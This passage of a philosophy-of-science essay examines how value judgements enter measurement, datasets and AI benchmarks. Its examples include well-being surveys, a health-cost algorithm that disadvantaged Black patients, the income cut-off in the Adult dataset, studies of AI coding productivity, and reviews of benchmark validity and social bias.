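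Peters answers that anyone in charge of the values would do the job badly if they ignored the psychologists. Holroyd similarly argues that a scientist can defend her definition anywhere in her article except in the conclusion. Both replies answer the charge of waste, but Peters and Holroyd also concede that findings about orphans can be good reasons to change a definition. Anyone who concedes that can't treat the definition as something to settle once, before the research starts.

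The many smaller value judgements raise a further problem, which Holroyd takes from the philosopher David Ludwig. A sociologist who studies whether religious people have more friends has to define "religious" and "friend", but her definitions contain other disputed words, which also need defining, and so on without end. Holroyd thinks this overstates the problem, because a finding can be stated with two or three if-clauses, and rewriting the main claim is worthwhile even if some value judgements remain unstated in the method.

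He then separates whether scientists should write conditionals from whether doing so makes science value-free, two questions that Alexandrova treats as one. He thinks scientists should write conditionals because they prevent mistakes. If an economist reports that savings correlate with class, and she means the class people say they belong to, a colleague who defines class by occupation could misuse the result. But he doesn't think conditionals make science value-free, because the economist still chose her definition partly out of respect for how people describe themselves.

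Peters could reply that she made that choice before the science began. He observes that people who call science value-laden because of its definitions assume that defining is part of science, which is itself a value judgement about what deserves to be called science. Holroyd finds it odd to say that scientists make these choices every day but never as scientists. Their disagreement has little bearing on step 5, because a finding about life satisfaction has the same meaning and the same evidence whether or not choosing the measure counts as part of science.

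### Inattention and imposition

Alexandrova worries less about whether mixed claims are logically respectable than about what happens when people rely on them. She describes two dangers. *Inattention* is scientists' failure to notice the value judgements they are making. For instance, an economist at the UK Treasury told a civil servant that cost-benefit analysis "is what evaluation means!" *Imposition* occurs when scientists build in a view of well-being that the people they study have good reason to reject. For example, eminent economists have proposed measuring national well-being by the average balance of positive over negative emotions. Citizens who care about trust, kindness or justice could fairly object that the measure leaves these out.

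The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that high income improves people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being. Whether a government concludes that economic growth makes people better off can therefore depend on which of the two it tracks.

Peters thinks the conditional form deals with both dangers, because a scientist who repeats her definition in her conclusion keeps everyone's attention on it, and she can't impose it if she never claims it is best.

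He is partly right about inattention. The conditional helps readers notice a choice only if the scientist has already noticed it. The Treasury economist would not have written "if we operationalise value as willingness to pay", because he didn't see that there was an alternative. Nagel had a similar worry. He thought that asking social scientists to state all their value assumptions was a good idea, but one that "verges on being a counsel of perfection", since people are unaware of many of their assumptions. He relied more on criticism from researchers with different commitments, though he expected this to work slowly, and less well in social science than in physics.

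Imposition is harder to prevent with a form of words. Suppose a ministry can afford either a faster railway or a subsidy for bigger houses outside the city. Researchers estimate the effect of each on residents, on two ten-point scales:

| Policy | Gain in emotional balance | Gain in life satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Faster railway | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Bigger houses | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The researchers can publish two true conditionals, that the railway is better under one definition and that the houses are better under the other. Neither is enough for the ministry to decide what to build. If it builds the railway, it acts on one of the definitions, and a resident who would rather have had the house must live with the result, however carefully the researchers worded their report.

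Peters would say that this is no failure of objectivity. He imagines a small scientific elite that studies only an obscure theory of well-being. People could criticise this arrangement on moral grounds, he grants, but the findings might still be perfectly objective. That is a fair defence of the findings, but Alexandrova's concern is whether citizens have reason to trust the values in a science that governments use to make decisions about them. She therefore wants the people affected to have a say in the definition.

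### Values may set the question but not the answer

If values can legitimately guide the choice of a measure, what stops a researcher from using them to get the result she wants?

Anderson (2004), in *Uses of Value Judgments in Science*, thinks that the usual defence of values in science does not rule out their misuse. The defence is that evidence supports a hypothesis only together with background assumptions, and the evidence never fully determines those assumptions, so scientists may choose some of them for political reasons. Feminist philosophers have used this argument to defend feminist research, but it could be used equally well to defend sexist research. Anderson proposes that scientists misuse values when they let them drive an inquiry to a predetermined conclusion.

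Anderson borrows Hugh Lacey's distinction between neutrality and impartiality. A theory is *neutral* if it neither presupposes nor supports any moral or political value judgement. Scientists are *impartial* if they accept a theory only because of its relation to the evidence and its epistemic merits. Anderson thinks science can do without neutrality, but she keeps impartiality. A survey of life satisfaction is not neutral if researchers present it as a survey of well-being, but they can still count the answers impartially.

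Douglas reaches much the same position through inductive risk. In another paper, *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, she notes that several philosophers of the 1950s and 1960s thought values could not be completely excluded even from how scientists justify their claims. On her view, values may play a direct role in choosing a question and a method, but after that only an indirect one, in deciding how much evidence to demand. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li apply this limited neutrality to AI benchmarks. They want researchers to draw on ethical values when deciding which tasks a benchmark includes and what kinds of validity it needs, and then to use only epistemic values to evaluate the results.

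However, a definition rules out some answers in advance. Alexandrova imagines an Aristotelian who believes that only virtuous people can flourish and builds virtue into her measure. Suppose her score is the average of a virtue rating and a happiness rating, each out of 10. A community of sociopaths with a virtue rating of 1 can't score above 5.5, even if they are all blissfully happy. If everyone else averages 7, she knows before measuring the sociopaths' happiness that they will score lower. Ordinary measures also rule out some answers. A life-satisfaction questionnaire can't show that someone who complains constantly is doing well, and a measure of emotions can't show that a tortured artist is.

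Anderson's test can handle this if we apply it to a measure and a hypothesis together. The Aristotelian's measure makes her claim about sociopaths true by construction, so the data can't test it. But the same measure could show that long commutes lower well-being or that they raise it, so the data can test a hypothesis about commuting. Elsewhere in her paper, in a passage Alexandrova quotes, Anderson says a study should leave a fair possibility that the evidence will count against the hypothesis.

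Alexandrova accepts impartiality in this form but thinks it does not address the two dangers she identifies. It keeps out further values once the definition is set, but it does not help if the definition is bad.

The philosopher Matthew Brown raises a more basic objection, which Mariko Nihei describes in a Japanese paper on feminist philosophy of science. He argues that defenders of the middle position still assume a "lexical priority of evidence over values", meaning that values may never take precedence over evidence. This assumption is one way to prevent wishful thinking, but Brown denies that we should take it for granted. Anderson's work gives some reason to take his objection seriously, since she holds that evidence can support value judgements, and it isn't obvious why a well-supported one should always give way. Still, a developer's conviction that his chatbot ought to be safe is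 no evidence that it is, so anyone who drops the priority rule needs another way to prevent wishful thinking.

### Is any measure then as good as any other?

If people choose measures based on their values, and those values differ, it can seem that nobody has grounds to criticise anyone else's choice. Max Weber came close to this view. According to Anderson, Weber thought we can use reason to work out how to reach our ends but not to choose between ultimate values, so each of us has to pick one as if joining a side in a war between gods.

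Many measures are bad for reasons that don't depend on disagreements about ultimate values. The five-minute rule for chats is a poor measure of helpfulness for any manager who wants customers' problems solved. A questionnaire that most people misread is a poor measure of life satisfaction, regardless of how much one values life satisfaction.

Anderson also argues that evidence can bear on values. Millions of people in Eastern Europe were once dedicated Communists and gave up those values when they found out what life under Communism was like. People also find, as they grow up, that some things they wanted badly were not worth having. She counts emotional experiences, such as the joy of seeing someone, as evidence about values. Critics worry that feminist researchers will ignore facts that are inconvenient for their politics, and Anderson points out that a fact can be inconvenient for a value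 only if it counts against it. The critics have therefore granted that evidence bears on values. They should fear dogmatism instead, and a person can hold a value without being dogmatic about it.

People who disagree about a measure can use evidence to argue for changing it. Suppose an inspector scores orphanages on food, warmth and vaccinations. A well-run institution with no permanent carers could get full marks. Research on children's attachment to their carers gives the inspector a reason to change the score, and he would be wrong to dismiss it as a matter of taste.

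People who know all the research may still disagree about whether friendship matters more than achievement. Alexandrova accepts that we can't find a single correct theory of well-being, but she notes that medical researchers routinely consult patients to build and defend measures for narrower purposes, such as assessing the subjective well-being of British people with Parkinson's disease. The researchers' choices can be better or worse even if several are defensible.

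### Four datasets

The argument fares differently with different data. In the table, step 4 holds wherever premises 2 and 3 both do.

| Dataset | 1. It omits things | 2. Selecting needed a standard | 3. The standard was non-epistemic | 5. The findings rest on value judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer log | Yes | Yes | For some uses | No |
| Web crawl | Yes | Only in part | For some uses | Not when they are simple counts |
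| Well-being survey | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes, unless conditional |
| Answers labelled "harmful" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, and the conditional is hard to write |

A city council may log the temperature to protect old people from heat, and a physicist may log it to test a model of the atmosphere. If the thermometer works, both will record 31°C at three o'clock. The council's values explain why it keeps the log but don't affect the readings. If the council announces that the afternoon was "dangerously hot", that description does depend on its values, because it has to decide how much risk counts as dangerous.

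The statement that 40% of the pages in a web crawl are in English is as value-free as a temperature reading. A claim about what people in general think, based on the same pages, may well be false, but the error comes from a biased sample rather than a value judgement. Values come in when someone filters the crawl to keep only "good" pages. If whoever builds the filter can define "good", for example as having no spelling mistakes, they can report a result that is conditional on that definition. Without a definition, nobody can tell what calling the pages "good" adds to the result.

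The argument fits well-being surveys best. Researchers usually choose a definition of well-being because they think it captures what is good for people, so a finding stated in terms of well-being includes that judgement. They can remove the judgement by stating the finding in terms of what they measured, but it returns when a government relies on the finding to make people's lives better.

The conditional form works less well for the dataset of harmful answers. Suppose a developer pays three annotators to read 1,000 answers from each of two chatbots and tick a box if an answer is harmful. If the developer tells them to tick the box when an answer states a lethal dose, they can estimate without appraising, much as the physiologist does with anaemia. If the developer tells them only to look for "harmful" answers, each annotator has to decide for herself what is bad enough to count. The developer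 then can't write "if we operationalise harm as $O$", because the three annotators used three versions of $O$ and none of them wrote theirs down. The developer can at best write "if harmful means whatever these annotators ticked".

The developer also has to decide what to do when the annotators disagree. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li note that this decision can affect whether success on a benchmark carries over to the outside world, and they ask whether labels for toxic language should reflect regional differences or just one culture. Suppose all three annotators tick 20 of chatbot A's answers, exactly two tick another 40, and only one ticks a further 100. For chatbot B the numbers are 30, 20 and 60.

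| An answer counts as harmful if | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| All three annotators tick it | 2% | 3% |
| At least two tick it | 6% | 5% |
| At least one ticks it | 16% | 11% |

Chatbot A looks safer if an answer counts as harmful only when the labels are unanimous, and chatbot B looks safer under either of the other rules. A careful developer could publish all three rows and let readers choose. But if he uses the labels to train a filter, he has to pick one rule. The filter will then block answers according to that rule, and its users won't see that there were others.

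## When the available variable stands in for the wanted one

The psychologists and developers in these examples at least chose their measures, but often nobody does. In *The Limits of Data*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) recalls asking a researcher who was building AI to make "good art" how the team had defined that for its training data. The team had used Netflix's figures on engagement hours. Nguyen objected that a tool trained this way might learn to make addictive things rather than good ones. They answered that if he could show them a large dataset with a better definition, they would use it. He thinks such a dataset is very unlikely ever to exist.

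The viewing hours were already on file, like the opening and closing times of chats in the earlier example, and nobody in that conversation claimed that good art is whatever people watch for longest. People who use data because it is already on file may not have made a value judgement at all.

### Does a default count as a judgement?

Suppose a head teacher wants to find the pupils who need extra help. She ranks them by days absent, because the attendance register is already on the school's computer. One girl comes to school every day but can barely read, so she gets no help.

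The case for calling this a value judgement is the same as for the firm that forgot about privacy. The girl is in the same position as if the head had decided that attendance matters more than reading. The head could also have paid for a reading test, so even a choice made purely for convenience put saving money ahead of the information a test would have provided.

However, the head, like the firm's managers, may simply have forgotten. The register also omits hunger, bullying and poor eyesight, and it would be absurd to conclude that she thinks they are all trivial. Whether she forgot or decided matters to anyone who wants to change her mind, because if she never thought about reading, they only need to mention it rather than argue that it is important.

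If she knows that the register is a poor guide to who needs help and uses it anyway, she has judged it good enough, which is a judgement about how bad the resulting mistakes are, like the pathologist's judgement about borderline growths. If she doesn't know, she hasn't made that judgement, although people can still blame her for not checking. One way to find out is to tell her about the girl. If she then keeps the ranking as it is, she can no longer call the omission an oversight.

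### How some variables come to be on file

Organisations mostly keep records for their own purposes. An insurer lists each procedure because it has to pay for it, but it has no reason to list treatment that a patient needed and never sought.

The design of a form can also limit what anyone records. Nguyen takes an example from *Sorting Things Out*, a history of classification by Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star. Early mortality statistics could not include more causes of death than the standard form had lines. Adding a cause was very hard because hundreds of national offices would have had to change their forms. The international classification of diseases has separate codes for falls from a chair, a bed, a wheelchair, a commode and playground equipment. For falls in the natural world, it has one code for cliffs and another for everything else, including trees and haystacks, so a researcher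 who relies on these codes cannot study falls from trees separately.

Nguyen concludes that every classification represents some group's interests. The codes for falls support this conclusion, since they are most detailed for the accidents of people who live in towns. The number of lines on a form is weaker evidence, because it may reflect only the size of the paper.

Other variables are convenient because they measure unlike things in one unit, which sociologists call commensuration. A hip replacement, a month of insulin and an hour with a psychiatrist have little in common, but each has a price, so a hospital can add them up for each patient and rank patients by the total. Such totals tend to leave out things without an obvious price. In Nguyen's example of a proposed overpass, planners can put figures on faster journeys and new business more easily than on noise, ugliness or a wall that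 divides a neighbourhood.

Numbers also have to make sense to people who don't know the original context. According to Nguyen, the historian Theodore Porter describes information as "communication with people who are unknown to one another". Nguyen gives each of his students' essays a letter grade and several paragraphs of comments. The comments depend on what the student was trying to do and on months of shared discussion. A law school can do little with thousands of such comments, but it can average the grades.

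Porter's example, drawn from the economist Witold Kula, is the measurement of land. A "hide" was the amount of land that could support an average family. To measure one, an assessor had to know the soil, the fish in the river, the deer in the woods and what happened to all of them in a drought. An official in a distant capital couldn't check any of this. Societies tended to switch to acres as they came under large central bureaucracies. Acreage is easier to verify, but it doesn't measure whether the land can support a family.

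In a reply to Nguyen, Stephen Downes objects that this trade-off applies only to data aggregated from many people in many contexts. Data about one person in one context can keep the detail. A diabetic's own log of her blood sugar, with notes on what she ate and how she slept, would be an example. This narrows Nguyen's claim without refuting it, since he was writing about the large datasets that institutions collect, and most data used for machine learning are of that kind.

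### Health costs and health needs

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a case in which the convenient variable was money. Many American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex health needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial algorithms to decide who needs them most. By industry estimates, hospitals and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people a year.

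The algorithm in the study used a year of a patient's insurance claims, but not race, to predict her total medical costs for the following year. The hospital treated the prediction as a score for health need. It automatically identified patients in the top 3% for the programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

Outside researchers rarely see how such a product works, but here they had its inputs, target variable and scores, along with the later bills and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. At the threshold for automatic identification, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

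The algorithm predicted cost accurately for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost 35,541 dollars on average and White patients 34,059. An engineer who checked the algorithm against its target variable would therefore have found almost nothing wrong. But Black patients cost 1,801 dollars a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All the patients had insurance, but poverty can still keep people from care, for instance if they lack transport or can't leave work. Obermeyer and colleagues also cite evidence of distrust in the health system and of doctors treating Black patients differently.

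To estimate how many people this affected, they simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. In the simulation, the share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The swap relied on how sick patients turned out to be, which an algorithm can only predict. So the researchers also trained three new models on the hospital's data that differed only in their target variable, and looked at the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

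| Target variable | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

A realistic correction therefore nearly doubled the share of Black patients, from 14.1% to 26.7%, though the swap raised it much more. But the corrected model was somewhat worse at finding the most expensive patients.

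It is hard to say whether choosing cost was a value judgement. Cost was in the claims data and easy to measure, and the rest of the industry used it. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms, it scored them on how well they predicted cost. But the programme was partly meant to save money, and cost is a reasonable target for that purpose.

The manufacturer's reaction suggests that the harm to Black patients was an oversight. The company repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the result. The researchers then worked with it on a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients with the same score as white patients by 84%. Combining health and cost in one index requires someone to decide explicitly how much each should count, a judgement the old target had let everyone avoid.

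Counting chronic conditions isn't neutral either, because it gives an underactive thyroid the same weight as heart failure. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that there is no single precise way to measure health, and that any of their three targets could be justified.

### A cut-off at 50,000 dollars

Researchers who study fairness in machine learning often test their methods on Adult, a dataset drawn from a 1994 survey of Americans, by predicting whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a review of the field's data, records that Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker donated Adult to a public repository in 1996 with this cut-off as the target variable. They intended it as a general test of algorithms on socially relevant data.

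Other people made Adult a test of fairness. *Datasets*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning, says the dataset became popular largely because few other public datasets include race and gender. Researchers also liked the repository because it was easy to use and let them compare their results with earlier ones. Each new paper on Adult made it more useful for comparison, a process that also keeps AI benchmarks in use. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) counted more than 300 fairness papers that used Adult.

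"Retiring Adult" reports that the Adult dataset's income cut-off of 50,000 dollars is unusually high. The median income in 1994 was 26,000 dollars, and 50,000 was at the 76th percentile for the whole population, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. A program that always answered "below 50,000" would therefore be right for 76% of people overall, 88% of Black people and 89% of women. A standard model trained on Adult shows the same pattern, with an accuracy of 85% overall, 91.4% for Black people and 92.7% for women. Models more often do worse on disadvantaged groups, so Adult is an untypical case on which to test a method alone.

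Adult records only whether a person's income was above the cut-off. To try other cut-offs, Ding and colleagues had to find the original survey, whose exact identity nobody had documented, and match Adult's columns to more than 400 candidate variables. With the actual incomes from that survey, they built datasets with cut-offs between 6,000 and 70,000 dollars and trained a model on each.

They used two common criteria of fairness. *Demographic parity* requires the model to predict a high income for the same share of each group. *Equal opportunity* requires it to correctly identify the same share of high earners in each group. How badly the models violated these criteria, and how much accuracy was lost in fixing the violations, depended heavily on the cut-off. Satisfying either criterion reduced accuracy significantly more with a cut-off near 25,000 dollars than with one near 50,000. A researcher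 who used only Adult could easily conclude that a model can be made fair with little loss of accuracy.

High cut-offs also left so few people earning above the line that the estimates for equal opportunity became too uncertain to compare methods properly.

Nothing suggests that Kohavi and Becker had any view about fairness when they set the cut-off, and most later researchers inherited it. When Ding and colleagues built a replacement from newer census data in *Retiring Adult*, they deliberately kept 50,000 dollars in their main income task, though they also offered other cut-offs. Their reason was epistemic, since they wanted the task to be able to stand in for Adult. *FETA* (2022), a paper on training fair neural networks, instead used 30,000 dollars because the results in *Retiring Adult* indicated that unfairness was most severe around there. That cut-off suits researchers who want a hard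 test of their method, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know how unfair a typical model is.

### Code written, released and downloaded

Software companies log almost everything a programmer does, so anyone studying whether AI makes programmers more productive has many variables to choose from. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) compared several of these variables using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code.

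They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. Developers from the same year who seemed not to use AI would have made a poor comparison, because some were probably using it privately. The tools were of three kinds: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; supervised agents, which write and edit code while the developer watches; and autonomous agents, which take on a whole task and return the result for review.

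The table gives the changes 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a set of related changes that a developer saves together, and a pull request is a request for colleagues to review changes before they become part of a project.

| What the researchers counted | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | All three kinds of tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | 17.3 times as many |
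| Commits | +36% | +109% | 2.8 times as many |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | 2.5 times as many |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | 1.5 times as many |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | 1.3 times as many |

The last figure excludes any effect from autonomous agents, because the researchers could not estimate how much agents contributed to releases. All the figures are observational, so something other than the tools may explain part of the increase. For example, developers may adopt a tool just as they start a busy period. As a check, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two tools without AI. One had no lasting effect on commits and the other raised them by about 23%, so a busy period could explain only a small part of the increase.

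The researchers then looked at whether people used the new software. Apple's App Store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 a month by April 2026. New releases also rose on Google's stores for Android apps and browser extensions. However, total use of each month's new apps in their first three months stayed flat or fell on all three stores. They measured use by downloads on Google's stores and by the number of ratings on Apple's. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025.

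AI has made programmers 180% more productive if productivity means commits, and 30% more productive if it means releases. If it means how much people use the new apps, there is no sign of a gain. These are conditionals of the kind Alexandrova describes, and all three can be true. A newspaper that reports only one has in effect chosen a definition of productivity for its readers.

Demirer and colleagues used commits as their main measure of coding work. They explain that there is no consensus on how to measure a programmer's productivity, whereas commits come in natural units, other researchers already track them, and developers make them often. The other measures in the table were harder to use. For instance, the analysis of one agent, Claude Code, covered 17,346 adopters for commits but only 2,800 for releases, because most had released nothing in the weeks before adoption. A researcher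 who insists on releases because they are more meaningful may therefore have to give up about five-sixths of the sample.

The gap between the rows has several possible explanations. Coding agents write wordy code, which inflates the count of lines. Demirer and colleagues put most weight on a bottleneck, since people still have to review, test and release what the AI writes. The flat downloads could mean the extra apps are poor, or that users have no more time than before to discover new ones, and the data can't separate these explanations.

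Downloads are also an imperfect measure of usefulness. The study doesn't cover software that firms write for their own staff. A scheduling program for the twelve nurses on one ward might be very useful without appearing in an app store.

*Who is using AI to code?* (2026), a study of about 160,000 developers, found a similar gap. It estimated that AI writes 29% of the Python functions in American code but had raised developers' total code contributions by only 3.6%.

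### What unrecorded judgement hides

Collecting less data would make the harm from a poor proxy harder to detect. Obermeyer and colleagues could show the harm to Black patients only because the hospital had recorded race, diagnoses, blood tests and bills. The manufacturer had kept race out of the algorithm's inputs. If the hospital had also kept it out of its records, the algorithm would have harmed Black patients just as much, and nobody could have measured it.

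The hospital's racial categories were crude. Anyone who identified as Black was counted only as Black, even if they also identified with another group, so the study couldn't examine people who belonged to more than one group. But without some categories, the study would have had nothing to compare. *The Bondage of Data Tyranny*, a published reply to Nguyen, agrees with most of his essay but likewise argues that some social categorisation is necessary.

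The discretion of the hospital's doctors corrected very little of what the algorithm missed. The doctors saw details from patients' records and could enrol people whom the algorithm had not automatically identified. Of the patients in the programme, 19.2% were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that picking patients at random from those with the same scores would have made that share 18.3%, and that picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have made it 26.9%. This isn't a clean test of the doctors' judgement, since enrolment also depended on administrative matters such as which practice a patient attended.

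People who use their own discretion can apply values that outsiders never see. Nguyen, citing the sociologist Jennifer Lena, recounts that the US Congress once worried about nepotism and corruption in the National Endowment for the Arts' grants, and made the agency justify its decisions by ticket sales. Nguyen is right that ticket sales are a bad measure of art. But the experts who had chosen before had their own tastes and may have favored friends, and a taxpayer couldn't tell which had decided a grant. Anyone can see what a rule about ticket sales rewards, and can object to it.

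Nguyen argues that well-meaning officials come to ignore whatever the numbers leave out. The health algorithm supports his view, since a whole industry had settled on cost as its measure. But the remedy for both the algorithm and the Adult dataset was more data. The hospital had its patients' diagnoses and test results as well as their bills, and the Census Bureau had kept the exact incomes that Adult reduced to two categories.

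## What AI benchmarks count as ability

A hospital that uses a poor measure of health need harms its own patients, but a poor benchmark can misdirect a whole field because rival developers all build systems to score well on it. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li argue that ethical values enter a benchmark when its makers choose the tasks and a standard of validity, and again through path dependence, the tendency of early choices to make later alternatives harder to adopt. They model this account on the history of IQ testing.

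### The parallel with IQ tests

Calling a child intelligent both describes what she can do and praises her, so intelligence is a thick concept. Psychologists observe only how people do on particular tasks, such as defining words, solving visual puzzles or repeating a string of digits, and someone has to decide which tasks belong in the test. Experts disagree about this even within one culture. Binet and Simon made the first IQ test in 1905 to help schools identify pupils with learning difficulties, so they had reason to prefer tasks that resemble schoolwork. A hospital choosing nurses would have had reason to include other tasks.

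SuperGLUE, a language benchmark, involved a similar choice. Its overall score, an average across eight tasks, is meant to measure progress towards general-purpose understanding of English. None of the eight involves detecting toxic language, a task that HELM, a later benchmark, includes. Raji and colleagues suspect that SuperGLUE's makers mostly used what was easily available. If so, the omission may have been an oversight, like the head teacher's.

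Psychologists also have to show that an IQ test measures something worth measuring. They often point out that scores predict health and success at school and work, which is persuasive because people care about those outcomes. Machine learning developers usually test a model on examples drawn at random from the same dataset as its training examples, which shows little about how it will do elsewhere. To learn more, a developer has to choose which other settings to test, since speech recognition software, for example, might work well in a quiet office and badly in an ambulance.

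Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li call this decision inevitably value-laden. That seems right when the developer is deciding whom to serve. But once an ambulance service has asked for the software, whether accuracy in the office predicts accuracy in the ambulance is a factual question.

Benchmarks resemble school tests only up to a point. A child who scores badly may lose her place at a good school, whereas a low score does a model no comparable harm, and its later users lose out instead. Developers can also change a model far more thoroughly to pass a test than a school can change a child. The choice of tasks therefore has more influence over which abilities models develop than it ever had over the abilities of pupils.

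### How a benchmark shapes its successors

Suppose a school gives its pupils an IQ test and puts the high scorers in a class with better teaching. They learn more, so they do better on the next test, and the school concludes that the first one had correctly identified the able children. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li describe a similar loop in machine learning:

1. Researchers adopt a benchmark, and one type of model does best on it, perhaps because the tasks happen to suit that type.
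2. Researchers and funders put more work into the leading type. They tune it, write software for it and buy hardware that runs it well.
3. The extra work raises its scores.
4. Other types of model have had less work and fall further behind, so researchers have less reason to try them, or to build benchmarks on which they might do well.

After a few rounds, no one can tell from the scores which type of model would have won with equal effort. The computer scientist Sara Hooker has found several cases in which a research idea succeeded because it suited the available hardware and software rather than because it was better than its rivals. Language benchmarks may have had a similar effect. Seven of the eight tasks in GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, involve matching sequences of words. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li ask, without answering, how much this helped transformers, the type of model behind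 today's chatbots. Transformers have since done well on many tasks unlike GLUE's, so the benchmark is unlikely to explain all of their success.

A firm buying software now needs to know how current models compare. A research council deciding whether to fund a neglected type of model would rather know how the types would compare after equal investment. Benchmarks can measure only the first, and finding out the second would be very expensive.

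Kalaitzidis (2026), in *The Evaluation Trap*, describes a loop that changes the concept being measured as well as the models. People gradually start using a word to mean whatever the benchmark measures. For example, researchers might start out thinking that reading includes following an argument and noticing irony. After ten years of working on a test that asks systems to find an answer in a paragraph, they use "reading" to mean that task. Only researchers who still have the old concept can see that a high score falls short of it. Kalaitzidis contrasts this loop with Goodhart's law, which assumes a stable target that the measure stops tracking.

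To break the loop, Kalaitzidis proposes an audit that starts from the claimed ability, before anyone builds the benchmark. He applies it to a 2026 proposal by Dupoux and colleagues for AI systems that learn autonomously. The auditor first states the claim, here that a system can learn from real interaction without people managing its training. Next she identifies a theory behind the claim. One that Kalaitzidis considers relevant is cybernetics, which treats learning as the correction of errors through live feedback. She then works out what the system would need under that theory, which here is some way for the environment's responses to keep changing its behaviour. Finally, she asks whether a system without that mechanism could pass the test. If the test only counts how many tries a system needs to reach a set score, a model that can no longer change might pass because of its earlier training.

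The audit is useful for assessing claims about how a system works, though a shopkeeper who wants correct invoices has less reason to care. Kalaitzidis says his framework should be rejected if ordinary benchmarks predict behaviour in new conditions at least as well as benchmarks built his way. That is a fair test, but his evidence so far is a worked audit, which doesn't compare how well the two kinds of benchmark predict behaviour.

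### What 445 benchmarks define and sample

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews how researchers build benchmarks for language models. The review started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search of titles and abstracts reduced these to 2,189. A language model then screened out off-topic articles, leaving 522, and 29 expert reviewers read those and kept 445. Each of the 445 introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

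| Feature of the benchmark or its article | Share |
|---|---|
| The article defines the ability under test | 78.2% |
| All the tasks come from datasets that were easy to obtain | 12.3% |
| Some of the tasks come from such datasets | 27.0% |
| The benchmark uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| The article reports uncertainty or a statistical test | 16.0% |
| The article gives evidence that the benchmark is valid | 53.4% |

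About a fifth of the articles never define what they measure. Roughly half of the definitions that are given are contested. The main text gives 47.8%, but the counts in the appendix (225 contested and 203 widely agreed) imply slightly more than half. Alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as people want, often have contested definitions because they rely on words like "harmlessness".

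People can disagree about a definition without disagreeing about morality. For example, two psychologists with the same values can still disagree about whether recalling a memorised proof counts as reasoning. The review shows how often researchers had room for a value judgement, but not how often they made one.

Using data because it is easy to obtain can make a benchmark misleading even when everyone agrees on how to define the ability being tested. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. The exam uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score is weak evidence of how well the model handles large numbers, which are difficult for language models.

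The findings have some limits. Two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the articles and agreed moderately, scoring 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, some of which are very influential.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark makers should define the ability they want to measure, separate it from other skills, choose a representative set of tasks, and disclose the weaknesses of any data they reuse. They should also check whether test questions have leaked into training data, use statistics to compare models, analyse the errors, and argue explicitly that the benchmark is valid. Bean and colleagues apply these recommendations to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Solving the problems takes reading comprehension as well as arithmetic, so they suggest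 rating how much of each skill every problem requires. They consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but are more cautious about using it to support claims about logical reasoning.

The eight recommendations don't cover which abilities deserve a benchmark, so a team could follow all of them and produce an excellent test of something as narrow as solving crosswords.

### Whose world the questions describe

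*Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks* (Kraft, Simon and Schimmler, 2025) looked at the people and places in the questions. It studied the articles presenting 30 popular benchmarks: the 20 most cited still in active use, and ten others that often appeared in developers' reports on leading models. None of the articles gave better social representation as a reason for creating the benchmark, and only one described any steps to achieve it. All but one of the benchmarks were in English only.

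The researchers then analysed the contents of 20 datasets. One dataset includes the question "Did the Queen have any brothers or sisters?" They linked "the Queen" to Elizabeth II and looked up her gender, occupation, religion and country in Wikidata, a public database. They repeated this for the other people, places and events they could identify, and found biases of gender, religion and geography in many of the datasets. Branford and Kraft (2026) summarise the result in *The Benchmark Trap* by saying that several datasets contain too many questions about men and Western places.

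Whether a benchmark has too many men depends on what it is compared with. Two of the benchmarks, NaturalQuestions and BoolQ, took their questions from Google searches. If people search for men more often than women, a dataset can reflect those searches accurately and still represent women badly. Kraft and colleagues define bias as a skew that follows existing inequalities of power, so their finding of bias is a mixed claim. A reader who only wants to predict how a model will handle typical English searches could accept their counts without calling the result a bias.

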